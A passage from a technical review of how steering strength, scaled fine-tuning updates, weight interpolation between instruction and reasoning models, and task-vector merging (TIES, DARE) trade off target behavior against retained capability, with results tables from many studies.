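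In the six-token example, the variance is 2.01 after a context in letters of either case. It is 0.81 after digits, because the most likely next tokens are the two digits, which have equal log-odds. If the three kinds of context are equally common, the average variance is 1.61 and the loss rises by about 0.81α². This approximation gives increases of 0.20, 0.81 and 3.23 at α = 0.5, 1 and 2, while the exact increases are 0.21, 0.86 and 2.92. It is therefore good up to the strength that turns one concept into the other and too high beyond it.

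### What happens at extreme strength

A real transformer has further layers after the steered one, and it normalizes its vectors, which means rescaling them to a standard length. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the vector that reaches the end of the network as

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything the later layers add. Each of these layers normalizes its input first, so R(α) stays within fixed limits however large α becomes. One last normalization then divides the whole sum by its length. As α grows, h and R(α) shrink to nothing relative to αv, and only the direction of v remains.

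The model's output then no longer depends on the prompt. A question about geography and a request for a poem would produce the same probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy stops rising, because the predictions have stopped changing. The simplified model has no such plateau, since without normalization its loss ends up growing in proportion to α. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues also use this loss of dependence on the prompt in a rule for choosing α.)

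### Tests on eleven models

The eleven models range from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen3-8B, and include versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered them toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and medicine. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B wrote 500 texts expressing it. In the main experiments, the researchers compared these with 500 texts that the model being tested produced from an empty prompt.

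The rise and fall of individual tokens' probabilities appeared across models and concepts. Under strong steering toward joy, for example, the likeliest tokens included "happiness" and "laughter". However, the plots mostly tracked the eight tokens that were likeliest at α = 200, so they provide little evidence about whether off-target tokens peak earlier. When an early layer was steered, the tokens that became likeliest were often unrelated to the concept. The theory requires the likeliest tokens under strong steering to be those with the most extreme log-odds, which was true at the last layer but generally not at middle layers. This difference makes sense because only the last layer is followed by just normalization and a matrix, which is close to the simplified model.

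The S-shape appeared less reliably. At each strength, the researchers sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts and used Gemma 3 12B to check whether the concept was present. They describe their prediction as "more often true than false" across the additional models, layers and concepts. The curves were erratic for early layers, less consistent for Llama 2, and less clean for harder concepts such as lying. At some strengths, the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the text degenerated without expressing the concept.

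At least one failure came from the measurement. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 1B toward evil, the measured presence of the concept rose, dipped and rose again. The early rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil. A more precise prompt for the judge removed most of that rise. Judging errors may therefore account for much of the disagreement with the theory, although they can't explain the punctuation.

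Cross-entropy gave the clearest results. On a million tokens of web text, it rose in every model as α moved away from 0 in either direction, then leveled off at high strengths. In a talk also called *Towards understanding steering strength*, Garreau (2026) showed plots of the increase in cross-entropy, with axes running up to 30 for GPT-2 and 40 for Gemma 3 1B. A model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would have a cross-entropy of about 10.8. At the extremes, the steered models therefore seem to do far worse than guessing, because they assign high probability to the wrong tokens.

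MMLU scores also fell as Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered further toward evil. Izawa and colleagues saw almost no change in MMLU for an "evil" persona. Raw coefficients from the two projects aren't comparable, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues may have steered harder.

### Whether steering always makes a model worse

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". Under their assumptions, this is true at every strength. If the model's probabilities match the data exactly, steering increases cross-entropy by the KL divergence of the steered model from the original, averaged over contexts. KL divergence is never negative, so neither steering nor any other edit could improve such a model's average predictions.

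The argument depends on testing the model on the same mixture of text it learned from. On a single task, the loss can fall at first, as it can with weight edits. The loss's slope at α = 0 is the average log-odds of the tokens the model predicts minus the average log-odds of the correct ones. Suppose a task uses contexts in capitals and the right answer is always b. In the six-token example, the loss on this task falls from 3.00 without steering to 1.60 at α ≈ 0.92. It then rises to 2.32 at α = 2 and 3.33 at α = 3, above its value without steering. The average loss over all contexts rises throughout.

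Steering has also produced gains of this kind in real models on mathematics. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors from the difference between correct solutions by GPT-5.1 and a smaller model's own attempts. They chose the layer and strength on 60 problems and tested on 280 others. With Qwen3-8B, all five steering methods raised accuracy, from 81.4% to between 82.9% and 84.3%, which means they solved four to eight more problems. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, the best method raised the number solved from three to eight. With Llama 3.1 8B, the change on the 280 problems ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 3.2. For both models, differences of a few points on 280 problems could be partly due to chance.

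Vectors trained directly for a task give stronger evidence. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that steering vectors trained by reinforcement learning matched most of the gains in mathematics from full fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a trained vector at the last layer mainly made the model more likely to open its answer with a token such as "To" or "Step". Adding such a token to the start of the answer by hand recovered much of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a smaller part for Llama 3.1 8B. The vector's effect is the reweighting in the formula for p_α(z). An opening that suits a worked solution is wrong for most other text, so the same vector can improve results on a mathematics test and still raise the average loss.

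### Splitting steering into angle and norm

The theorems describe how much loss a given α causes but explain little about what goes wrong inside a transformer. *Why Steering Works* (2026) proposes that normal activations lie on or near a curved surface in activation space, and that capability falls as steering pushes them off it. Curves based on this idea fit the measured results well, but they don't specify the surface's shape, so they don't show which kinds of steering do the most harm.

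One possible cause is the length of the activation. Adding αv turns an activation toward v and usually lengthens it. If the activation starts at a right angle to v and the relative strength is η, its length grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) and its cosine with v rises from 0 to η/√(1 + η²). A cosine of 1 would mean the two point the same way. Louapre's best setting for the Eiffel Tower, η ≈ 0.53, would give a cosine of 0.47 and make the activation 13% longer. The setting that produced gibberish, η ≈ 0.73, would give a cosine of 0.59 and make it 24% longer.

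In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found that seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity almost entirely in the direction of an activation rather than its length. Simple classifiers could detect these concepts almost equally well from full activations and from activations rescaled to length 1, while classifiers that used only the length did little better than chance. For sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with full activations, 92.4% with rescaled activations and 53.4% with length alone.

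Spherical steering rotates each activation toward v and keeps its length unchanged. Aparin and Gaintseva compared it with a version of ordinary steering that adds just enough of v to each activation to reach the same cosine and leaves the extra length in place. The resulting activations differ only in length. The two methods performed about equally well at low strengths. At high strengths, spherical steering had much higher perplexity on Wikipedia text and usually lower accuracy on 300 MMLU questions, even though the result above seems to favor it. The effect on the target behavior was similar on average.

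To isolate the effect of length, they then took spherical steering and multiplied the length of each rotated activation by a fixed factor. The averages below compare the original length with one 20% greater. Perplexity is relative to the unsteered model, and behavioral change is in percentage points:

| Cosine with v | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Behavioral change, original length | Behavioral change, 20% longer |
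|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.12× | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71× | 1.69× | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98× | 6.21× | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8× | 83.5× | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the extra 20% of length nearly halves perplexity, but it is still 83.5 times normal, which makes the model unusable. At 0.3, where steering already achieves most of its behavioral effect, length makes almost no difference. The angle is therefore by far the more important setting in practice. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was especially sensitive to the angle. At a cosine of 0.7, its perplexity rose to 453 times normal at the original length and 282 times normal with the extra 20%.

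These figures also allow a rough check of the α² rule, because the logarithm of the perplexity ratio is the added cross-entropy. At the original length, the added cross-entropy is 0.54, 2.08 and 5.02 for cosines of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. If activations start at a right angle to v, ordinary steering would need relative strengths (η) of about 0.31, 0.58 and 0.98 to reach these cosines. The added cross-entropy is therefore between five and just over six times η² in all three cases, but about nine times η² at a cosine of 0.1. For these averages, at least, the loss grows almost quadratically well beyond the strengths anyone would want to use.

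Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation helps because it has more room for information other than the target concept. Extra length may also help by limiting the errors that later layers add when steering gives them unusual input. Each layer normalizes its input, so making an activation 20% longer doesn't change what the next layer computes, but it does make that layer's contribution smaller relative to the activation.

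Changes in activation length can't be the whole explanation. When Aparin and Gaintseva added the same αv to every activation, restoring the original lengths afterward barely changed perplexity or behavior. At high strengths, rotating every activation by the same angle, which also preserves length, gave much higher perplexity than adding αv and restoring the lengths, even though the average cosine was the same. How the rotation is spread across tokens therefore matters too. With a single α, short activations turn further than long ones, so the same α can have a mild effect on one prompt and a severe effect on another. This is particularly true of Gemma 2 9B, where the standard deviation of the length across prompts at the steered layer was about 53% of the mean, compared with 6 to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models.

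## Scaling a single fine-tuning update

Scaling the update from one fine-tuning run by different values of λ produces a series of models, which can be used to plot a curve of behavior against retained ability. Each new point on the curve requires testing but no further training. Scaling an update back can restore most of the lost ability, but the amount of new behavior that then remains varies widely, even between updates with the same target and the same number of trained parameters.

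### From interpolation to negation

Before 2022, researchers were already testing image models on the line between the original weights and the fine-tuned ones. Ilharco and colleagues cite earlier findings that performance on a new task rises steadily along it, and that models partway along can improve greatly on the new task while keeping their accuracy on unrelated ones. (Others average the weights from before and after RLHF to reduce the alignment tax.)

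Task arithmetic extended the line backward, past the original model. Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that matches pictures to written descriptions. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits, car models and satellite images, and then subtracted each task vector to make the model forget that task. ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, served as the control task. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest one that left at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. In the terms used here, that is a capability budget of 5% of the starting score. The averages for the largest model were:

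| Edit | Accuracy on the target task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuning on the task | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% |
| Subtracting a random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Subtracting the task vector | 19.0% | 72.9% |

The random vector and the task vector each lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points. The random vector lowered target accuracy by 3.9 points and the task vector lowered it by 45.8, so the direction of the edit accounted for nearly all of the task vector's effect on target accuracy.

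Some tasks were much harder to remove within the budget. Digit recognition accuracy fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Scene recognition accuracy fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Perhaps scene recognition shares more features with object recognition than digit recognition does, so the edit reached the budget sooner.

Ilharco and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 Large less toxic by fine-tuning it on non-toxic comments instead of using subtraction. This left 1.8% of outputs toxic, compared with 0.8% after subtraction, and raised perplexity slightly more, to 17.2. But perplexity was the only control for the language model. A rule of this kind protects only what the control task measures, and neither perplexity nor ImageNet accuracy would reveal a loss of multi-step reasoning.

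### A robot policy at several strengths

Tcheng and Zhu provide unusually complete measurements of how behavior and retained ability change as an update is scaled. They edit OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements as tokens. The edits change only the language model it is built on, Llama 2. However, the retained ability they measure is task completion, which may not respond to scaling in the same way as knowledge or reasoning in text.

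The goal was to make a simulated robot arm carry objects higher without making it worse at its tasks. Training used two of ten tabletop tasks, placing a bowl on a cabinet and placing it on a plate. The other eight tested whether the arm kept its existing abilities. Each evaluation ran every task from 50 starting positions, for 400 attempts on the held-out tasks. The unedited policy succeeded on 96% of those attempts.

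Tcheng and Zhu trained between 8 and 384 numbers, each of which multiplies a fixed random pattern of weight changes. The total weight change is proportional to these numbers, so multiplying them all by 0.6 applies exactly 60% of the update. They compared two ways of finding the numbers. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that runs groups of attempts from the same start and makes the actions in the better ones more likely. CMA-ES is an evolutionary search that tries random variations and moves toward those with the best scores. Both methods rewarded height on successful attempts and penalized success rates below 90%, but only on the two training tasks, so nothing in training protected the other eight tasks.

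The two baselines required no training. Adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the carry height by about 2 mm without hurting performance. The other baseline held 20 neurons associated with "up" at a constant activation. With that activation set to 10, the arm carried objects about 7 mm lower than before, and held-out success fell to 63%. With the activation set to 20, success fell to 2%.

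The 256-parameter GRPO update did much better. At full strength it raised the carry height by an average of 65 mm on the training tasks, where the arm still succeeded 93% of the time. Success on the held-out tasks dropped to 54%. The arm succeeded 98% of the time on the held-out task most like the training tasks, putting the bowl on a stove, so the other seven must have averaged about 48%.

At λ = 0.60, the same update raised the carry height by 32 mm, and held-out success returned to 93%. The first 60% of the update therefore lowered success by only 3 points, while the remaining 40% lowered it by another 39 points and added 33 mm of height.

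Under the quadratic rule, the loss at this strength would be 15 points, not the measured 3. Chance can't explain the difference, since the margin of error on the measured loss is about 3 points with 400 attempts. A power law through the two measurements would need an exponent of about 5. One likely reason for the difference is that success, like accuracy on a multiple-choice test, changes in steps. The arm can drift some way from its usual path before it drops or misses anything.

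It would be a mistake to conclude that scaling back always works better than the rule predicts. Tcheng and Zhu also report the height each update kept when they scaled it until held-out success reached 90% or 75%. The table compares these results for the two 256-parameter updates with a prediction that assumes height grows with λ and loss with λ². (Heights are converted from their scores, at 22 mm per unit.)

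| | GRPO | CMA-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Height gain at full strength | 65 mm | 127 mm |
| Held-out success at full strength | 54% | 24% |
| Height gain at 90% success, predicted | 24 mm | 37 mm |
| Height gain at 90% success, measured | 36 mm | 10 mm |
| Height gain at 75% success, predicted | 46 mm | 69 mm |
| Height gain at 75% success, measured | 51 mm | 29 mm |

For CMA-ES, the prediction is more than twice the actual value at 75% success and nearly four times the actual value at 90%. This is because the update damaged the held-out tasks at low λ and raised the arm mostly at higher λ. At full strength (λ = 1), CMA-ES gains almost twice as much height as GRPO, but when both updates are scaled to 90% success, GRPO keeps more than three times as much height gain as CMA-ES. Testing only at λ = 1 would therefore have favored CMA-ES, even though GRPO is the better choice for anyone who cares about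 the other tasks.

Part of the contrast comes from update size. Among adapters with at least 32 parameters, CMA-ES updates were about a third longer on average than GRPO updates. Tcheng and Zhu removed this difference by scaling every update to the same length. The height gain then grew with the number of trained parameters N, as N^0.52 for GRPO and N^0.23 for CMA-ES, while held-out success stayed similar for the two methods. Going from 32 parameters to 384 would multiply the gain by about 3.6 with GRPO and 1.8 with CMA-ES. Since the length is fixed, the extra parameters must have allowed a better update direction.

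The optimizer also affected the update's direction. GRPO updates with different numbers of parameters had an average cosine similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.17 for CMA-ES. Tcheng and Zhu suggest that gradients still identify useful directions as the number of parameters grows, whereas ranking random variations becomes less informative. This is plausible but not established, because CMA-ES also had 2.4 to 4.8 times as many attempts to learn from and the two methods optimized slightly different objectives.

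Adding parameters did not always help. At 90% held-out success, GRPO kept an arm raise of 26 mm with 128 parameters, 36 mm with 256 and 28 mm with 384. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Even with only 8 trained parameters, GRPO cut held-out success to 64%, while raising the arm by 4 mm.

### Personality vectors

An experiment on personality traits found no such loss, even at twice the strength of the trained update. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on dialogues that express high or low levels of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They scaled each of the ten task vectors to 20 strengths from 0.1 to 2.0, which gave 200 models. They interviewed each model with items from a personality questionnaire, and GPT-4o scored the answers from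 1 to 5.

Trait scores followed the coefficient closely, with correlations above 0.9. Scaling could set agreeableness anywhere from 1.1 to 4.9, and the effect continued past λ = 1. At full strength, a model with low agreeableness produced text expressing interest only in useful people. At double strength, its text insulted the reader and promised to discard them. Sun and colleagues saw no notable difference across the whole range on AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge replies to general instructions.

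AlpacaEval could probably have detected a collapse, since scores on it fell when the researchers added five personality vectors together with coefficients that summed to more than 2.0. But it is poorly suited to detecting a moderate loss of reasoning ability, because most general instructions don't require a long chain of steps and a judge can prefer a fluent reply that contains a mistake. GSM8K accuracy would have been a better check, as Raj's steering results suggest.

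Sun and colleagues used GSM8K problems only to compare activations. The original and fine-tuned models had very similar activations on these problems, so the researchers infer that general reasoning is undisturbed. This is weak evidence, because activation change only moderately predicted forgetting in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. The comparison also covers only the fine-tuned models, which correspond to λ = 1. If the quadratic rule holds, a loss too small to notice at λ = 1 would be four times as large at λ = 2. The results show at most that strong personality edits can leave a model able to hold a conversation and follow ordinary requests.

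Negative coefficients worked less well than they had for toxicity. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have raised it, but the reported scores are below those of the unedited model for all five traits, even though Sun and colleagues write that the traits increased. Agreeableness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 3.60. Some edited models also answered questions about themselves with disclaimers that an AI has no feelings. The ten vectors have cosine similarities above 0.3, presumably because they all encode how to chat as a person with feelings and opinions. Subtracting any one removes some of that shared ability along with the trait.

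### Refusal edits restricted to a circuit

Raising λ also strengthens any changes in the update that are unrelated to the target behavior. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) try to leave such changes out of an update meant to make a model refuse one kind of harmful request, such as requests for help with crimes, while still answering harmless ones.

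They first run the model on harmful prompts followed by either the opening of a refusal or the opening of a compliant answer. They compare the two cases to estimate how much each output channel of the MLPs contributes to refusing. They keep the top 15 or 20% of channels, which contain less than 5% of the model's weights, and call this set the circuit. They then fine-tune two copies of the model, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the circuit's weights. The update is the difference between the two copies' weights.

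To choose the coefficient λ, they sweep it from 0.1 to 3 and pick the value that gives the most refusals of harmful requests while the model still refuses fewer than 10% of harmless ones. This limit on over-refusal serves as their limit on capability loss, and they raise it to 15% for health and legal advice, where the line between harmful and harmless is less clear.

As a control, they made the same kind of edit to the same matrices without restricting it to the circuit, and tuned it to a similar rate of harmful refusals. The results for two models were:

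| Model and category | Harmful refused, unrestricted | Harmful refused, restricted | Harmless refused, unrestricted | Harmless refused, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, crime | 86.0% | 83.6% | 15.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hate | 79.6% | 83.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, health | 49.2% | 51.4% | 13.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 46.8% | 42.6% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, sexual | 63.6% | 63.8% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
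| Gemma 3 4B, crime | 83.0% | 90.8% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, hate | 85.0% | 91.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, health | 52.4% | 52.2% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, legal | 34.0% | 36.8% | 6.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, sexual | 75.0% | 74.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

The unrestricted edit refused more harmless requests than the restricted edit in six of the ten cases and fewer in four. For Llama, both edits refused an average of 65.0% of harmful requests, but the unrestricted edit refused an average of 8.3% of harmless requests and the restricted edit 5.6%. Almost all of that gap comes from crime, without which the averages are 6.5% and 6.3%. For Gemma, the restricted edit refused somewhat more of both harmful and harmless requests.

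Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the advantage to the choice of channels. Large gains also appear elsewhere. With the restricted edit, Gemma 3 12B refused 84.0% of harmful sexual requests, against 65.8%, and refused half as many harmless ones. But the benefit is too irregular to count on, and each result comes from a single run. In another control, which edited the least relevant channels at the same λ, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests was about 20 points lower. It also refused only about 1% of harmless requests, so that edit may have been weaker, and a larger coefficient might have closed some of the gap.

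The restricted edits did little harm to knowledge and arithmetic. MMLU stayed within 1.5 points of the original in both models, and GSM8K fell by at most 1.2 points in Llama and 2.5 in Gemma. Instruction following fell further in Llama, whose IFEval score dropped from 73.9% to 65.4% after the edit for sexual content and to 68.9% after those for health and legal advice. These scores compare the restricted edits only with the original models, so they don't show whether the restriction protected the other abilities.

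### Between an instruction model and a reasoning model

With personality and refusal, reasoning is an ability that the edit might damage. Several groups have studied the opposite case, in which the edit adds reasoning. Developers often release an instruction model, which answers directly, and a reasoning (or "thinking") version, which first writes out a long chain of thought. Mixing their weights gives

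θ = (1 − λ)θ_instruct + λθ_thinking = θ_instruct + λ(θ_thinking − θ_instruct)

so the difference between the two plays the part of the task vector, even if the developer did not train one from the other.

*Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this with two versions of Qwen3-4B and tested each mixture on AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and IFEval. The last column gives the share of AIME answers that included an explicit thinking stage.

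| λ | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | AIME answers with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.6% | 41.3% | 83.5% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 52.2% | 48.9% | 79.7% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 55.8% | 61.3% | 70.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 59.6% |
| 0.6 | 71.0% | 66.2% | 85.9% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80.5% | 66.2% | 86.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 80.4% | 65.8% | 86.6% | 99.9% |

Explicit thinking is almost absent at λ = 0.4 and universal at 0.6, so it doesn't grow in proportion to λ. Most of the gain in science accuracy comes before that switch, while most of the gain in mathematics accuracy comes after 0.4.

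Instruction following falls by almost 15 points and then recovers completely, a dip that tests at only λ = 0, 0.6 and 1 would have missed. The weights in the middle are probably not damaged, even though the dip looks like a loss barrier. At λ = 0.5, at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 93.0% of the prompts, compared with 89.5% for the instruction model, so the mixture could usually follow the instructions but did so inconsistently. Wu and colleagues point out that some prompts limit the length of the answer, and the average reply grew from 1,174 tokens at λ = 0 to 6,492 at 0.4 before shrinking to 1,445 at 0.6.

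Other measurements agree that the last part of the update adds more length than accuracy. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, averaged five mathematics tests for two pairs of models:

| λ | Qwen3-4B pair | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.4% | 34.6% |
| 0.3 | 81.0% | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 57.6% |
| 0.7 | 89.9% | 66.2% |
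| 1 | 88.2% | 67.3% |

At λ = 0.7, the mixtures' average scores were within about a point of the reasoning model's or higher, and they used roughly 30% fewer tokens. Results varied by test. In the 7B pair, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 91.9% at λ = 0.5, above the reasoning model's 89.6%. On the much harder AIME 2024 problems, the same mixture scored 20.0%, no better than the model at λ = 0, while the reasoning model scored 43.3%. *OckBench* (2025), which measures accuracy together with token use, also reports a small loss. A Qwen3-4B mixture at λ = 0.6 scored 20.0%, compared with 13.5% for the instruction model and 22.0% for the reasoning model.

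To locate the jump in accuracy more precisely, Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, tested λ between 0.60 and 0.70 in steps of 0.01, with 20 repetitions each. For the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, most of the gain on AIME 2024 came between 0.60 and 0.63. On the harder AIME 2025 it came between 0.61 and 0.65, and on a still harder contest it began only around 0.69. A coefficient chosen on easy problems can therefore be too low for difficult ones. The position of the jump can also vary with the same weights. Wu and colleagues place it between 0.4 and 0.6 in Qwen3-4B, while Lan and colleagues find it around 0.6 to 0.7 in the same pair of models.

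No mixture collapsed, and scores on GPQA held up. Creative writing scores fell at some values of λ, mainly because the mixtures combined two answer formats or left stray thinking markers in the text. Lan and colleagues had expected problems because the two versions are unusually far apart. The distance between them is 7.9% of the length of the weight vector for the 4-billion-parameter pair and 3.8% for the larger pair, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs of models that others had merged successfully.

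Moving a short way off the straight line damaged the models far more than moving a long way along it. When Lan and colleagues set a random half of the update's entries to zero and doubled the rest to compensate, the models lost nearly all ability to use language. This is equivalent to applying the full update and then shifting each weight up or down at random by the amount the update had changed it, so the random shift is exactly as long as the update. Chen and colleagues found random changes harmless over a considerable distance, but this one was evidently too large, even though the update itself left the model working.

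## Interference when several updates are merged

When several task vectors are merged, the update for one behavior can disturb the others. The resulting loss in performance is called interference. It arises partly because the updates change the same weights in conflicting ways, and partly because the combined update is too large.

### How task vectors conflict

Suppose one task vector makes a model more polite and another makes it more concise. They change three of its weights as follows:

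| Weight | Politeness | Conciseness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Second | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| Third | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

The two changes to the first weight have opposite signs and almost cancel, so neither behavior gets the change it needs. The changes to the second weight are equal, so their sum is twice as large as either alone. Only the politeness vector changes the third weight. Setting λ to 0.5 would bring the second weight's change back to +0.3, but it would also halve the change to the third, and the changes to the first would still cancel.

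Conflicts also affect capabilities that neither update was meant to touch. For two task vectors, the quadratic approximation becomes

capability loss ≈ ½λ²(τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + 2τ₁ᵀHτ₂)

The first two terms are the losses from the separate updates. The third is positive if both updates push the model the same way along a direction in which the loss curves sharply, and negative if they push it in opposite ways.

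Two task vectors can be at right angles and still interact strongly. In the earlier model with two weights, the loss has curvature 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second. The edit (0.6, 0.8) raises the loss by 18.3, and the perpendicular edit (0.8, −0.6) raises it by 32.2. Their sum, (1.4, 0.2), raises it by 98.0, almost twice the total of the two separate increases. If the second edit had the opposite sign, the sum would be (−0.2, 1.4) and would raise the loss by only 3.0.

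Task vectors can interfere even when they are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so the angle between them is an incomplete guide to interference. Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different image tasks were usually close to orthogonal, and speculated that this is why adding them works. The main exceptions were related tasks, such as reading digits and recognizing traffic signs. The researchers judged each merge by normalized accuracy, the merged model's accuracy on a task divided by that of a model fine-tuned for that task alone. Merges of two CLIP image classifiers averaged 98.9%. With all eight task vectors available, the best merge reached 91.2%, while one model trained on all eight tasks together reached 99.4%.

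### How long the sum becomes

The length of a sum of task vectors follows from

‖τ₁ + … + τₙ‖² = Σ‖τᵢ‖² + 2 Σ τᵢ·τⱼ

where the second sum runs over all pairs. If the vectors are orthogonal, every τᵢ·τⱼ is zero. With n vectors of equal length r, the sum then has length √n × r and the average has length r/√n. For eight vectors these are 2.83r and 0.35r. Multiplying the sum by λ = 1/√8 ≈ 0.35 brings it back to length r, the length of a single update.

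As a rule of thumb, a single edit's effect on behavior grows with λ and its capability loss grows with λ². The next table adds up these effects across edits, on the assumption that the interaction terms cancel out on average.

| λ for a sum of eight | Length of the edit | Share of each update applied | Capability loss, compared with one full update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.83r | 100% | 8 times |
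| 0.35 | r | 35% | the same |
| 0.125 (plain average) | 0.35r | 12.5% | one eighth |

The coefficient λ must be smaller when the vectors point partly in the same direction. If every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.3, roughly the lowest value among the personality vectors, the sum of eight vectors would have length 4.98r, and scaling it back to r would require a λ of 0.20.

In experiments with CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues scaled the whole sum by one coefficient and found that values from 0.3 to 0.5 were close to optimal in many cases. The value of 0.35 for eight vectors falls inside that range. This comparison is only a heuristic, since no theory requires a merged update to be as long as a single one. The range also covers merges of different sizes, and the same rule gives 0.71 for two vectors, which is well outside it. The best coefficient varied a good deal between experiments, so they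 recommend tuning it each time.

A λ that raises average accuracy can still lower accuracy on individual tasks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, merged CLIP models for the same eight tasks. Average accuracy was 65.8% with plain averaging and 69.1% with λ = 0.3, compared with 48.0% for the unedited model and 90.5% for the separate fine-tuned ones. Switching from plain averaging to λ = 0.3 raised accuracy on house numbers from 64.2% to 80.2%. But it lowered accuracy on scene recognition from 65.3% to 55.2%, below the unedited model's 62.3%, even though the merge included a task vector for scenes. This is one reason to give each task its own coefficient or to learn the coefficients from data.

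### TIES and DARE

Two methods from 2023 try to reduce interference by changing the task vectors before combining them. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced one that removes small changes and then resolves disagreements over sign. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes the steps:

1. In each task vector, set the smallest changes to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise.
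2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and keep the sign of the total.
3. Average only the changes that have this sign, multiply the result by λ and add it to the original model.

Suppose three task vectors change a weight by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, and TIES keeps all three changes in its first step. The total is positive, so TIES then drops the −0.2 and averages the other two, which gives +0.4. A plain average would give +0.2. The TIES result is close to the changes for the first two tasks, but further from the third task's −0.2 than the plain average is.

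DARE, from *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), randomly sets a share p of each task vector's entries to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p, so that the average change stays the same. At p = 0.9, the remaining entries become ten times as large. In tests on language models, even at p = 0.9, the internal vectors for each token kept a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the model before dropping. Dropping entries without enlarging the rest usually gave worse results, and the gap grew with p.

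After DARE at p = 0.9, two task vectors overlap on only about 1% of the weights, but the changes there are ten times larger, so the dot product of the two vectors stays the same on average. Each vector also becomes about √10 ≈ 3.2 times as long. This is equivalent to adding a random shift three times as long as the original update, and a model still works after such a shift only if that update is small. Dropping even half the entries of the unusually long update between Qwen3's instruction and reasoning versions destroyed the model's ability to use language.

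Li and colleagues compared the methods on two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B, one for chat and one for mathematics:

| Test | Adding task vectors | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 42.6 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 43.8 | 45.0 | 47.0 |
| Average of the two | 43.2 | 42.7 | 42.1 |

Models merged with TIES and DARE did better at mathematics and worse at chat than models merged by addition, and their average score was slightly lower. This looks more like a shift from one source model toward the other than a reduction in interference. Both methods beat addition on four text classification tasks with BERT, a much smaller and older language model. Average accuracy was 46.5% for addition, 66.0% for TIES and 54.0% for DARE.

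### Merging publicly available language models

Most merging experiments use models that the researchers fine-tuned themselves on clearly separate tasks. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, instead downloaded 12 fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Different people had trained these versions for purposes such as medicine, finance and home automation, and each set of 12 included at least one with its refusals removed. The researchers merged random selections of 2 to 12 versions and tested the results on 16 benchmarks, including MMLU. They tested TIES but not DARE. TSV-Merge, which Crisostomi also presents, and Iso-C both work on the main directions of each layer's update.

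The table gives the average change in accuracy from the unedited model, in percentage points:

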